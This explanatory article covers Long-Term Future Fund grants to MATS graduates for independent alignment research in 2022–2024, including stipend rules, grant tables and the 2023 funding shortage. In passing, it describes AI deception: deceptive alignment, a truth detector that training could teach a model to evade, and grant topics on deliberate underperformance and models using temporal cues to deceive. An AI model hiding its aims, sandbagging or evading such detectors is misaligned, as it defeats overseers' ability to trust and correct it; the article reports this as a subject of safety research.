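# Long-Term Future Fund grants to MATS alumni for independent alignment research, 2022–2024

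## The Long-Term Future Fund, MATS and why graduates applied

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a small grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. It ran from 2017 to 2026 within EA Funds, an organisation that distributes donations through several themed funds. It made mostly small grants to reduce catastrophic risks, above all from advanced AI. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) is a training programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

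Between 2022 and 2024 the fund repeatedly gave MATS graduates personal grants to continue their research without an employer or university directing it, which people in the field call independent research. This became a common next step partly because jobs were scarce and partly because the fund and MATS had become closely linked. The fund paid for some of MATS, and MATS taught its scholars how to apply to the fund.

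### The fund and its money

In their payout report *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted 327 grants worth $12.16 million over the sixteen months from January 2022. The report is the fund's public account of its grants for that period, with short descriptions of most and longer explanations of a few. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, so any count from the public list is likely to be incomplete.

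Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety in this period, provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. Asya Bergal chaired the fund while working at Open Philanthropy, an overlap that both sides decided to end in 2023. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, Bergal and the chair of a sister fund would step down. Open Philanthropy also switched from giving the fund grants to matching small donors' gifts two to one, up to $3.5 million.

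In a public forum thread, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), the fund's managers discussed why a funder as large as Open Philanthropy needed a small one between it and researchers. One manager estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, and doubted that Open Philanthropy could handle that many. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker added that only one person there was then working full-time on technical AI safety grants. The organisation also had no open application for that kind of research, so a junior researcher who wanted a few months' pay had few places to apply besides the fund.

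### How an application became a grant

Anyone could apply at any time of year. According to *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime*, the fund considered requests from $1,000 to $500,000, and occasionally more. A fund manager evaluated each application, usually alongside another job. For most of the period, Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, was the only full-timer.

Accounts differ on how many people then evaluated each application. One manager said in the AMA that two or three people usually rated it. Another wrote that a single person evaluated the vast majority of grants and the chair then gave them a sanity check, because there were so many applications that little time was left for discussion. According to a third comment, more people weighed in when a grant was large or near the funding bar, the lowest rating at which the fund would pay, which makes the first two accounts easier to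 reconcile. A few months' stipend was not large by the fund's standards, so one manager's opinion probably settled many of these requests.

Managers approved half of the applications that passed a first screen, or 37.4% of all applications. The median response took 29 days, but some took much longer. In September 2023, when the fund was short of money, Zhang said the average was about two months and called the delays "obviously very bad".

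Fund managers used a rule of thumb to set stipends, which Parikh described in an appendix to the payout report. The manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to live, and took 70% of it. For someone who could earn $150,000 a year in industry, a six-month stipend would come to about $52,500. If the request was close to the calculated amount, the fund paid it in full. Otherwise, the manager considered an adjustment based on the applicant's track record, more readily downwards than upwards. The chair and Parikh then reviewed the amount.

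Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, described the same anchor as "industry stipend minus 30%". Habryka reasoned that much lower pay would lose strong researchers to industry, while much higher pay would attract people who like the idea of money with little supervision. Habryka also thought that self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees, since they cover their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Applying that in full on top of the discount would bring the stipend back to 84–98% of the industry wage, so the rule evidently left room for judgement.

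### What MATS offered

MATS began in late 2021 as a trial at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), so its early cohorts were called SERI MATS. Three of the people behind it, writing under their forum names, introduced it that December in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (ozhang, evhub and Victor W, 2021). Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was the mentor.

By the second cohort, the programme had half a dozen mentors and the format it would keep. Each mentor wrote selection questions and took on the applicants who answered them well. Scholars first studied online, then moved to Berkeley, California, for a full-time research project. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* argued that many capable people stayed out of alignment research for mundane reasons, such as having no contacts, no peers to talk to and no financial cushion. The programme offered $6,000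 for the preparatory stage and $16,000 for the Berkeley stage, plus housing and office space. Mentors' time was the scarce resource, and the calls for the next two cohorts promised scholars only an hour or two of it each week.

The MATS extension let selected scholars continue their projects after the main programme. It began as a vague promise of more funding at the mentors' discretion and grew into a phase longer than the main programme. The table is based on the organisers' plans for the two 2022 calls (the second is *SERI MATS Program*) and their later reviews for the other two cohorts.

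| Cohort | Preparation (online) | Research phase | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 4 weeks of reading, then a 2-week research sprint | 8 weeks | Further funding for promising scholars |
| Winter 2022–23 | 6 weeks, part-time | 8 weeks | 2 months, in Berkeley or London |
| Summer 2023 | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 18 September to 1 January, mostly in London |
| Winter 2023–24 | About a month, for one mentor's scholars only | 10 weeks | 1 April to 19 July, mostly in London |

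The last two cohorts had 60 and 63 scholars, each chosen from more than 400 applicants. The programme cut its stipend from $40 an hour in summer 2023 to $30 an hour ($4,800 a month) the following winter, after a survey of alumni suggested that most would have come for less. The saving paid for about 18 more places.

During the extension, scholars were supposed to turn a project into a paper, often their first, while their mentors gradually stepped back. MATS supplied desks, coaching and seminars, but when deciding whom to admit, the organisers considered whether a scholar had already found independent funding. *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*, the spring 2023 call, described the extension as "pending mentor and funder review". According to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, the organisers' review of that cohort, admission rested mainly on the mentor's endorsement, the grade for a written research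 plan, and outside money, typically from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy, which the organisers treated as an independent check on the quality of the research. They accepted 25 of 33 applicants that autumn and at least 36 of 50 the next spring.

The fund's speed therefore mattered a great deal. In both of those cohorts, the extension began seventeen days after the research phase ended. The fund's median wait was about a month and its average was two months, so a scholar who finished the project before applying would usually have missed the start of the extension.

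### The fund's grants to MATS

The fund paid for the programme well before it paid many of the graduates. In February 2022 it gave Oliver Zhang $3,600 to run an alignment theory mentorship programme with Hubinger, which was almost certainly the original trial. In June 2022 it granted $316,000 for the programme and a retroactive $27,000 to Victor Warlop Piers de Raveschoot for managing the first two rounds. It also covered the $6,000 and $16,000 stipends for the winter 2022–23 cohort.

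Open Philanthropy also supported MATS from April 2022 and later gave $457,380 to Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, to host an extension of the program there.

Bergal evaluated the $316,000 grant and Parikh wrote it up. Parikh explained that when MATS started, junior people who wanted to try alignment research had very few openings, many of them informal arrangements that began with a cold email or a chat at a conference. MATS had created a good number of mentored places and still turned away many qualified people. But Parikh thought the programme had "fewer natural routes to enter a managed position" than an internship inside an organisation. An intern who does well can often stay on, whereas a successful MATS scholar's mentor might have no job to offer. Parikh noted that many fellows had gone on to LTFF grants for independent projects or had continued under the same mentor.

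### Why graduates turned to the fund

The best numbers on this gap come from *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Kidd and colleagues, 2024), which reports surveys of scholars at the start and end of the programme about their obstacles to a career in AI safety. Nearly every obstacle became less of a problem, but funding became more of one. By the end it ranked second, behind publication record, which more than 60% of scholars named. Timing may explain some of the increase, since scholars answered the first survey just after receiving a stipend. But funding had become less of an obstacle during the previous summer's programme, and one explanation Rocket and colleagues offer for the difference is that fewer mentors hired their scholars straight after the winter programme.

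Mentors thought that 43 of the 56 scholars they evaluated could probably get a first-author paper into a top conference within a year, but that only 23 could probably get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team. They still gave an average rating of 8.1 out of 10 for how strongly each scholar deserved support to continue. Many scholars therefore had mentors who wanted them to continue but did not expect a lab to hire them soon. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a broader survey of former scholars, gives a similar impression of the job market. It found that 54% had applied for a job since the programme and got past the first round of interviews.

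Forty-two scholars from the winter 2023–24 cohort asked the LTFF to pay for their extension, and 30 succeeded. That is a rate of 71%, compared with the 50% the fund had reported for screened applications in 2022 and early 2023. Five more scholars already had a grant they could use. The retrospective puts the 42 applicants at 76% of the cohort, although 42 out of 63 is two-thirds. The higher figure probably leaves out scholars who did not answer the survey. Either share was typical, since a fund manager wrote in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF Filling Critical Ecosystem Gaps* in late 2024 that more than two-thirds of each cohort usually applied. The manager saw these grants as a way for scholars to do useful research while they built a track record and looked for a job.

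MATS steered people towards the fund, so the application numbers are not purely a measure of need. As early as autumn 2022, its organisers told applicants that they expected graduates to join an existing organisation, stay in academia, or apply as independent researchers to the LTFF or the FTX Future Fund. The FTX Future Fund shut down within weeks, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. By winter 2023–24, the organisers had designed the compulsory research plan around the LTFF application form, and Thomas Larsen, a fund manager, was running workshops for scholars on how the fund made decisions. The share of scholars who felt confident about writing a grant proposal was 82% at the end of that programme, whereas 69% had felt unconfident at the start.

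Money may also have encouraged graduates to apply. The fund manager who wrote in late 2024 cited about $100,000 a year as a typical stipend, whereas the MATS rate of $4,800 a month comes to less than $58,000 a year. This comparison somewhat overstates the grant's advantage, since MATS also provided housing and an office and the fund provided neither. Still, for a scholar without a job offer, an LTFF grant involved a familiar application, provided a decent income and helped in getting into the extension.

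### The end of the fund

On 11 August 2026, EA Funds announced that the LTFF was closing and that a new Transformative AI Fund would take over much of its work. EA Funds counted more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or an average of less than $43,000. If the payout report counted grants the same way, about two-fifths of them were made in the sixteen months from January 2022.

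In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, Parikh (2026) gave several reasons for stepping back and stressed that other managers might not share all of them. Few funders made AI safety grants in 2017, but by 2026 several ran large programmes, including some for career transitions. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Parikh had come to doubt that full-time grantmaking produces the deep knowledge good grants require, which was why the fund had relied on people who spent most of their week doing research or running organisations. But making many small grants requires dedicated staff.

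Some of the grants Parikh was keenest on also raised legal difficulties, creating disproportionate work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund by then. Parikh's examples included grants to individuals rather than organisations, the kind MATS graduates had received.

The managers chose not to pass on the LTFF's name, because they thought the fund's reputation belonged to the people who had made its decisions. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains how the charity would replace the LTFF, one of two grantmakers it had relied on in this area since 2023. Lowe Lundin leads the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time team, and individuals with early-stage projects can still apply at any time. The new fund received about $0.9 million of the LTFF's remaining money as a seed grant. The old managers kept control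 of the other roughly $2.8 million and planned to distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had just started, where several funders share evaluators and split the cost of grants. Some of them planned to keep making grants part-time, there or at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and Parikh became an adviser to the Transformative AI Fund.

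## Which graduates were funded and how the fund chose them

The LTFF's payout reports for 2022 to early 2024 list 20 grants publicly described as continuing or following work begun in MATS. These grants totalled $871,035 and went to at most 23 people. Bergal and colleagues list the first seven, made by April 2023. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list the other 13 in the next payout report, which covers May 2023 to March 2024 and includes a few grants dated April. The fund certainly paid many more graduates, because MATS is missing from a lot of grant descriptions.

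### The labelled grants

Each monthly figure is the grant divided by its length in months and, for the one team, also by its four members. Interpretability, the most common subject, means trying to explain a neural network's behaviour from what happens inside it. Mechanistic interpretability does this by working out the network's individual computations.

| Grantee | Awarded | Amount | Length | Per month | Purpose |
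|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Sep 2022 | $48,000 | 6 months | $8,000 | Alignment and interpretability |
| Nicky Pochinkov | Sep 2022 | $50,000 | 6 months | $8,333 | Theory of how machine-learning models work |
| David Udell | Oct 2022 | $100,000 | 12 months | $8,333 | Conceptual research and explaining others' work |
| Jeremy Gillen | Oct 2022 | $40,000 | 6 months | $6,667 | Alignment in model-based reinforcement learning |
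| Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito, Georgios Kaklamanos | Mar 2023 | $167,480 | 6 months | $6,978 | Detecting what a model treats as true |
| Matt MacDermott | Mar 2023 | $24,000 | 3 months | $8,000 | Theory of goal-directed agents |
| Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | Apr 2023 | $32,000 | 4 months | $8,000 | Combining human and AI thinking ("cyborgism") |
| Jonathan Ng | May 2023 | $32,650 | 6 months | $5,442 | Detecting what a model treats as true |
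| Anonymous | Aug 2023 | $48,451 | 6 months | $8,075 | Out-of-context reasoning in language models |
| Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski | Oct 2023 | $27,892 | 3 months | $9,297 | Extracting concepts from inside a model |
| Chris Mathwin | Jan 2024 | $28,325 | 6 months | $4,721 | Mechanistic interpretability of attention |
| Anonymous | Jan 2024 | $7,400 | 4 months, part-time | $1,850 | Mechanistic interpretability |
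| Keith Wynroe | Feb 2024 | $22,395 | 5 months | $4,479 | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Aidan Ewart | Mar 2024 | $23,159 | 4 months | $5,790 | Safety training that acts on a model's internals |
| Arjun Panickssery | Mar 2024 | $34,100 | 4 months | $8,525 | Self-recognition in language models |
| Yoav Tzfati | Mar 2024 | $62,150 | 4 months | $15,538 | Testing debate as a way to supervise AI |
| Garrett Baker | Mar 2024 | $17,500 | 3 months | $5,833 | How values develop during training |
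| Teunis van der Weij | Apr 2024 | $30,458 | 4 months | $7,615 | Personas and deliberate underperformance |
| Abhay Sheshadri | Apr 2024 | $15,075 | 4 months | $3,769 | Misuse, and removing knowledge from models |
| Danielle Ensign | Apr 2024 | $60,000 | 6 months | $10,000 | Mechanistic interpretability of the Mamba architecture |

The first seven grants total $461,480 and make up 2.1% of the fund's grants in that period and 3.8% of its grant money. The other 13 total $409,555. Zhang and colleagues give no overall total for the second period, but their listed and unlisted grants add up to about 141, worth $5.48 million. On that basis, the labelled grants rose to about 9% of all grants and 7.5% of the money.

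Most awards followed the programme's calendar. Four came in September and October 2022, after the summer cohort finished; three in March and April 2023, after the winter cohort; and seven in March and April 2024, around the start of the next extension. The grants also got smaller. The first seven averaged about $66,000, or $46,000 per person, and the next 13 averaged about $31,500. In autumn 2022 the fund was paying for six months or a year of open-ended research, but by 2024 it was mostly covering a three- or four-month extension.

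Excluding the part-time grant, the median rate was $8,000 a month, or $96,000 a year. The first seven grants ranged from $6,667 to $8,333 a month per person. Later ones ranged from $3,769 for Sheshadri to more than $15,000 for Tzfati, and three were below the $4,800 a month that MATS was paying by then. These rates are rough because the grant descriptions rarely separate pay from computing or travel costs. Some of the spread is expected, since the fund tied stipends to local industry pay.

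Several grantees received money more than once. Pochinkov received a further $71,695 for 12 months in October 2023, and Udell a further $80,000 for a year that December. Feuillade-Montixi received $43,159 for six months through a company, Prompt Human Inc. Baker's extension grant followed a $96,000 grant in October 2022 for a year of alignment research. All four later grants paid less per month than the earlier ones, by 10% for Feuillade-Montixi, 20% for Udell and more than a quarter for the other two. The fund had less money by then, which may be why, but the grantees could also have asked for less. Ng and Ewart had received smaller grants before their labelled ones, Ng's to study machine learning and Ewart's for part-time research.

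### Why the true number is higher

According to Zhang and colleagues, applicants usually wrote the short grant descriptions themselves. Whether a description mentions MATS therefore depends largely on what the applicant chose to write. The descriptions of the later grants to Pochinkov, Udell and Feuillade-Montixi don't mention the programme, and including those three alone would add $194,854 to the total.

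The winter 2023–24 cohort suggests how incomplete the set of labelled grants is. Thirty of its scholars told MATS that the fund had paid for their extension, but only seven labelled grants date from the weeks around the extension's start. If the other 23 scholars received similar amounts, the fund spent about $1 million on this cohort's extensions, more than on all 20 labelled grants together. Some of those awards probably came too late for the payout report. Others may be in it without the label. Hannah Erlebach, Egg Syntax and Oscar Balcells all received four-month research grants in March or April 2024, which fits the extension's dates, but the grant descriptions don't mention an earlier programme.

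The fund left 52 grants out of its reports entirely in the first period and 13 in the second. These matter less, because they would add only about three MATS grants if such grants were as common among them as among the published ones. Longterm Wiki's *6 months of funding for MATS 5.0 extension*, an entry in a third-party copy of the fund's records, lists a $52,000 grant to Aengus Lynch in January 2024 that does not appear in the payout report. It was either one of those 13 or missing for some other reason. The official record is EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which lists 1,591 grants from all of the organisation's funds between 2017 and 2025.

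A few other grants mention MATS without clearly following it:

- Viktor Rehnberg received $19,248 in July 2023 for a project on learned optimisation that was to begin as part of the programme.
- Shashwat Goel received $12,000 in September 2023 for three months of MATS research on removing knowledge from models. The description does not say whether the main programme had ended.
- Hoagy Cunningham received $35,923 in October 2023 to draft a paper by the end of "the SERI MATS phase" and to support later research.

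Counting all three would add $67,171. Jessica Rumbelow's $195,000 was seed money for a new organisation, Leap Laboratories, rather than a grant for independent research, but Matthew Gray, the manager who evaluated it, based the decision mainly on her work at MATS with Matthew Watkins. They had discovered anomalous tokens, fragments of text that make a language model behave strangely. The fund also made small grants to two people preparing for the programme, Viktoria Malyasova ($4,400) and Codruta Lugoj ($7,537).

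### How managers scored applications

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, an August 2023 post for donors by Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh, describes how the fund scored applications. The fund manager responsible for an application, called the principal investigator, weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could score it too. The fund made the grant if the average score was above the funding bar, which was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 when the post appeared.

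Managers mostly wanted to know whether an application would clear the bar, so they scored carefully near it and roughly elsewhere. They also preferred a grant that one manager loved to one that everybody mildly liked. Zhang and colleagues explain that they were looking for "hits". If a few grants produce most of the value, one person's strong enthusiasm is a better sign than general approval. Averaging leaves some room for this, since a 5 and two 2s average 3.0, which would have met even the August 2023 bar, while three scores of 2.5 would have failed.

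### The grant to the Hänni team

Only the largest of the 20 labelled grants, $167,480 for Hänni, Kozaronek, Laurito and Kaklamanos, has a published evaluation. Thomas Larsen, a guest fund manager who was running an AI policy organisation at the time, wrote the evaluation for the first payout report.

The team had spent MATS working on *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a paper by Collin Burns and colleagues about finding out what a language model treats as true, whatever it says. As a model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The method looks for a direction in the space of activations that separates true statements from false ones. Instead of relying on people to label the statements, it uses a rule of logic. The probability that the detector assigns to a statement q and the probability it assigns to the opposite should add up to one:

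P(q) + P(not q) = 1

For grants like this, Larsen asked whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded and how likely the team was to succeed.

On the first question, Larsen thought the broader problem was important. A method for extracting a model's knowledge could help against deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well while hiding different aims. But Larsen doubted that this particular approach would contribute much to a full solution, and expected slightly better monitoring at best. The detector would probably work only on average, and Larsen expected it to fail if developers trained a model until the detector no longer flagged it. A lab could then use the detector to discover that its system was deceptive but not to fix it, and would have to choose between continuing anyway and training against the detector. Larsen still saw some value in the detector, because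 evidence of deception could strengthen the case for stopping before the systems became more capable.

The answer to the second question was also mixed. The team had done reasonable work at MATS, including starting to replicate the original paper, but its application was not very specific. Larsen found more detail in a forum post by the team and picked out two ideas. One was to connect the method to mechanistic interpretability, which looked hard. The other was to improve the part of the method that pushes the detector towards definite answers, which is needed because the equation above holds even if the detector gives every statement a probability of one half. The team proposed looking at two statements at once, which gives more rules to check against. For example, the probability that p and q are both true cannot be higher than the probability of p alone.

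Larsen wrote that the ideas "don't seem amazing" but were reasonable to try, and expected most of the benefit to come from looking at a model's internals, seeing what happened and trying again. None of the four had an established research record, though they had published several papers.

Strong references from Burns and from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and MATS mentor, made Larsen "a lot more excited". Both were well placed to judge the work, but Burns had written the paper that the team wanted to extend, and Wentworth was living on a $180,000 grant from the fund. Larsen also liked the idea of teams attempting alignment research, and concluded that this one deserved a chance. Two months later the fund gave Ng $32,650 to continue a MATS project on the same paper, bringing its spending on this line of work to about $200,000, or 23% of the labelled money.

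A manager who expected little from a method could still fund the people using it. Oliver Habryka reasoned similarly about Alexander Turner, a more established alignment researcher. Habryka had long disagreed with Turner's choice of research directions, but counted the grants to Turner among the fund's best in recent years because Turner kept finding more in those directions than Habryka had expected. Recent graduates seldom had a record like that, so for the Hänni team the fund relied on a few months of MATS output and two references.

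### The shortage of 2023

The fund first raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022, when less money was available overall for work on the long-term future. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year. Applications kept rising, from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. By July 2023 the fund had $993,000 in reserve and had been spending about $1 million a month. Of the grants that cleared its bar, it put roughly the bottom 40% on hold until it could raise more money.

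Linchuan Zhang, posting as Linch (2023), wrote in a late August fundraising post that the fund wanted $6.2 million for the next six months, nearly all of it for grants. It expected about $700,000 in donations, which Open Philanthropy's two-to-one matching would turn into $2.1 million, leaving it $4.1 million short.

In the same post, Habryka named MATS as one cause of the backlog. Many participants had applied for money to continue their research, and their applications were "both highly time-sensitive and of higher-than-usual quality". Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, including the matching money, would pay for some of the best grants available in Habryka's time as a grantmaker. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who had just evaluated a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund a third to a half of them, far more than the fund could afford.

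MATS can explain only part of the shortage, though. Thirty-three scholars applied for that autumn's extension. The full-time labelled grants of three or four months averaged about $30,000, so requests of that size from all 33 would have totalled about $1 million, a quarter of the gap. The fall in donations and the end of Open Philanthropy's regular grants probably mattered more. In the September AMA, a manager reported that, of about 200 applicants, roughly 50–60% had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community and only 10–15% through a training programme such as MATS. These figures probably understate the number of MATS scholars, because many would already have known about the fund.

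The funding shortage was badly timed for the summer 2023 cohort, whose extension began on 18 September. In the AMA, Zhang said that managers were holding some applications until money arrived and trying to pass others to other funders, both of which made applicants wait longer. But the fund had decided to spend nearly all of its money on alignment, so MATS graduates were probably better off than applicants in fields such as biosecurity.

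Asya Bergal, speaking personally, suggested in the same thread that Open Philanthropy might fund some of the MATS scholars. Open Philanthropy still supported some individuals it found without an open application. Bergal estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. Even so, some Open Philanthropy funding would help explain why 25 scholars joined the extension that autumn while the LTFF's list includes only two clearly labelled grants between August and October.

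Donors responded quickly, and by 13 September they had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, worth $3.3 million after matching. By then, Linch no longer thought the fund would be very short of money over the next six months. The fund's bar for grants peaked around then and was back to roughly its early 2023 level by the second payout report, in June 2024.

### Applications near the bar

For the August 2023 post, Parikh ranked six months of applications by score, and Zhang used a random selection of them to write fictional examples of what the fund could afford at different budgets. In one example, which fits many MATS graduates, the mentee of a fairly prominent researcher asks for six to twelve months' pay for a project that the mentor is excited about but the fund managers and some of their advisers are not. The applicant is committed and above average but not exceptional. Zhang thought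 the typical application of this kind would have been just good enough to fund before November 2022 and slightly too weak after that.

Four of the labelled grants date from September and October 2022, just before the bar rose, so the fund might have turned down some of those graduates if they had submitted the same application a few months later. The Hänni team, which had to clear the higher bar, also had keen referees and a fairly unenthusiastic manager, but Larsen saw at least a modest use for the research.

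Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's other examples suggest that strong recommendations counted for a lot and that a disappointing first grant made a second one harder to get. Even with only $100,000 to spend over six months, the fund would have considered giving $55,000 to a highly recommended computer science PhD to spend a year looking for new ways in which advanced models fail. A recent master's graduate who wanted $75,000 to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations would have qualified only at a bar of 2.5 or lower. A computer science PhD whose earlier grant had produced little, and who wanted $85,000 to change direction, would have qualified only at the old bar of 2.0. The examples blend several real applications, however, and according to the post, their final order might not match any one manager's views.

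After the fund lowered its bar, Zhang and colleagues told donors that it would now narrowly accept the applications on a list of narrow rejections from the previous November. By then the managers were also comparing other applicants, including a master's student, with marginal MATS graduates.

In November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published another set of fictionalised cases, all narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. One was a request for $60,000 to continue six months of independent research into whether language models can tell the past from the future and use this to deceive. The applicant had published in major machine-learning venues and had expanded a volunteering programme for technical workers from 20 people to more than 150. The fund did not say whether it accepted this request. But if an applicant with that record was a borderline case, competition had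 probably increased since March 2023, when Larsen approved a team with no established record.

### A stricter bar for mechanistic interpretability

Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund also raised its bar for mechanistic interpretability because other organisations were now funding and hiring in that area. They attributed this interest to recent advances, some of them by the fund's own grantees. An LTFF grant would make less difference if a good interpretability researcher could find money or a job elsewhere, and the fund hoped to encourage work on other approaches to AI safety.

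This change affected MATS graduates directly, since four of the 13 labelled grants in the second report were for mechanistic interpretability. One of the four was Ensign's $60,000, the second largest of the 13 and one of the last labelled grants in the report. Zhang and colleagues called the change mild to moderate, and most of the managers remained optimistic about the field.

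## Whether independent alignment research is effective

The fund's managers never agreed on how well people do alignment research without an employer, although they paid for more of it than almost any other funder. Some thought that most grantees would have got more done in an organisation, while others thought that organisations distort research and that people do better outside them. Much of the argument depends on what a graduate would have done without the grant, since a grant can compare poorly with a job at a good lab and still be much better than leaving the field.

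### The case for an employer

Adam Gleave, a fund manager who later co-founded the research organisation FAR.AI, expressed scepticism about independent research in an AMA in December 2020, a year before MATS began. Gleave guessed that most independent researchers were less productive than they would be in an organisation, but accepted that many had no such option. Gleave therefore set a somewhat higher bar for independent researchers and wanted "a compelling case" that no organisation would suit the applicant.

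Gleave still saw a use for these grants. Employers avoid risky hires because firing people is painful and probation takes up a lot of supervisors' time. A funder can pay an unproven person to work alone for a while and produce something to show an employer. Gleave was happy to fund people who would probably be ready for a job within a few years, but did not want a large share of the field to work alone in the long term.

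Thomas Larsen took nearly the same view when evaluating a $50,000 grant to Joseph Bloom, who was not then a MATS graduate. Bloom was studying decision transformers, models that choose actions by continuing a sequence of earlier ones. He had found circuits in one of them, groups of components that together do a recognisable job. In the payout report by Bergal and colleagues, Larsen called the write-up solid and the area neglected. A referee had also ranked Bloom among the top three participants in ARENA, a technical training course for alignment researchers.

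Larsen urged Bloom to apply for jobs, because working in an organisation is "generally more productive than independent research". Larsen expected Bloom to be turned down for all of them because of the competition, and thought it would be great to pay Bloom to work alone if that happened. Bloom later received more funding and was mentioned in one of Anthropic's research updates. This suggests the work was useful, but Bloom might have done more in a team.

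Marius Hobbhahn, who had received $30,103 from the fund in February 2022, wrote that November in *Some advice on independent research* that independent researchers have to choose a question, plan the work and notice when it is going wrong. He argued that organisations usually want to hire people with these skills, and that researchers without them will probably produce weak work.

Hobbhahn also sketched how a typical grant goes, guessing from experience and from conversations with people considering this path. A plausible proposal wins funding, the researcher runs into obstacles and cuts the project down twice, then publishes something unfinished as the money runs out. Readers are encouraging, but the researcher is disappointed and moves on. Hobbhahn stressed that results vary enormously.

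Hobbhahn advised joining a programme such as MATS wherever possible. Many of the fund's MATS grantees were still in the programme, because their grants paid for the MATS extension, which gave them coaching and a mentor. They were independent more in their funding than in how they worked. The warnings about independent research probably apply more to the longer, open-ended grants of autumn 2022 than to the four-month grants of 2024.

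### Too few places

One participant in the same thread objected to Gleave's comparison with a job, pointing out that even entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence that someone could not do the work. Asya Bergal agreed and gave this as one reason for being excited about independent research. Gleave largely agreed too, having seen PhD programmes reject extremely talented people who would have got offers a few years earlier, but wanted to focus on helping organisations grow faster.

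The shortage also weakens Hobbhahn's paradox, which holds only if organisations can hire everyone who is good enough. In September 2023, Hobbhahn, who had just founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimated in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that there were perhaps two to twenty times as many capable people as jobs. The low figure is for people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high figure is for those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring.

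Hobbhahn had no solid method for this estimate, and as the founder of a new organisation he had a reason to see a gap. But the mentors' assessments of the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort also suggest a gap, since they imply that at least 20 of the 56 scholars could probably publish at a top conference but would probably not get a lab job.

Hobbhahn called independent research a "band-aid" and wanted more organisations, including ones run by fairly junior people, rather than more personal grants. People with families or established careers rarely accept the risk of working independently, and in Hobbhahn's experience women were less willing than men to take it. Hobbhahn suggested that funders give small teams $100,000–$300,000 per person for a year.

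One of Hobbhahn's examples was Kaarel Hänni's work on detecting what a model treats as true, which Hobbhahn thought deserved more than $500,000 for another year of development. A few months earlier, Larsen had funded Hänni's team with modest expectations, at about $42,000 per person for six months. Two well-informed people valued the same line of work very differently, so a graduate's chances must have depended a good deal on who read the application.

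Grants and organisations are not entirely alternatives. A participant in the 2020 thread noted that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had worked without alignment mentors, and saw an organisation as little more than a collaboration between independent researchers that had become permanent. Hobbhahn suggested that two to five people could work together on grants for half a year and disband if it went badly, an arrangement close to the Hänni team's grant.

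### Freedom from bad incentives

Some of Gleave's colleagues disagreed that organisations make people more productive. They thought independent researchers tended to do better because academia and industry reward the wrong things.

A commenter on the MATS review of winter 2023–24 imagined 10,000 people working on mechanistic interpretability and ten on agent foundations, the theory of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason. Nearly all the jobs, money and obvious next projects would be in interpretability, whether or not it was the better approach. A personal grant at least lets someone work in an area that has no jobs.

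But working without an established approach is hard. According to *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, independent alignment researchers need unusual skill in the philosophy of science and in research methods, partly because the field has not settled its basic concepts. Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, started from the same observation in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023) and concluded that the field needed more plans. He thought the existing teams might not have time to try ideas one after another, and wanted researchers to pursue approaches that would fail for different reasons. A funder could satisfy both arguments by backing unusual ideas only from people with unusually good judgement, but that would exclude most recent graduates.

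The labelled grants only partly support the incentives argument. Several of the first seven went to theory or to unusual ideas that few employers would hire for, such as Matt MacDermott's work on goal-directed agents and Quentin Feuillade-Montixi's on combining human and AI thinking. By early 2024 most were for interpretability or experiments on language models, which labs were also doing, so the best reason for those grants was the lack of jobs.

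### The chance of an exceptional researcher

In the September 2023 AMA that Zhang opened, a participant asked how much extra money in 2028 would be worth as much to the field as one more full-time safety researcher starting immediately. Two guest managers answered. Lauro Langosco guessed between $500,000 and $10 million, and Daniel Eth worked out an answer.

Eth assumed that a marginal researcher, one only just worth funding, costs $100,000 a year, and that money invested instead would earn 10% a year. The sum needed to pay that researcher indefinitely is then:

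$100,000 ÷ 0.10 = $1,000,000

Left to grow for five years, that sum becomes:

$1,000,000 × 1.1⁵ ≈ $1.6 million

If the researcher's output justifies continued funding, it must be worth roughly what it costs, so Eth valued it at $1–2 million in 2028 donations. Eth thought a decent number of people might be worth ten times as much, and a rare few a hundred times. Many marginal grants were therefore valuable mainly for the chance that the recipient would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research, and less for the few months of work they paid for.

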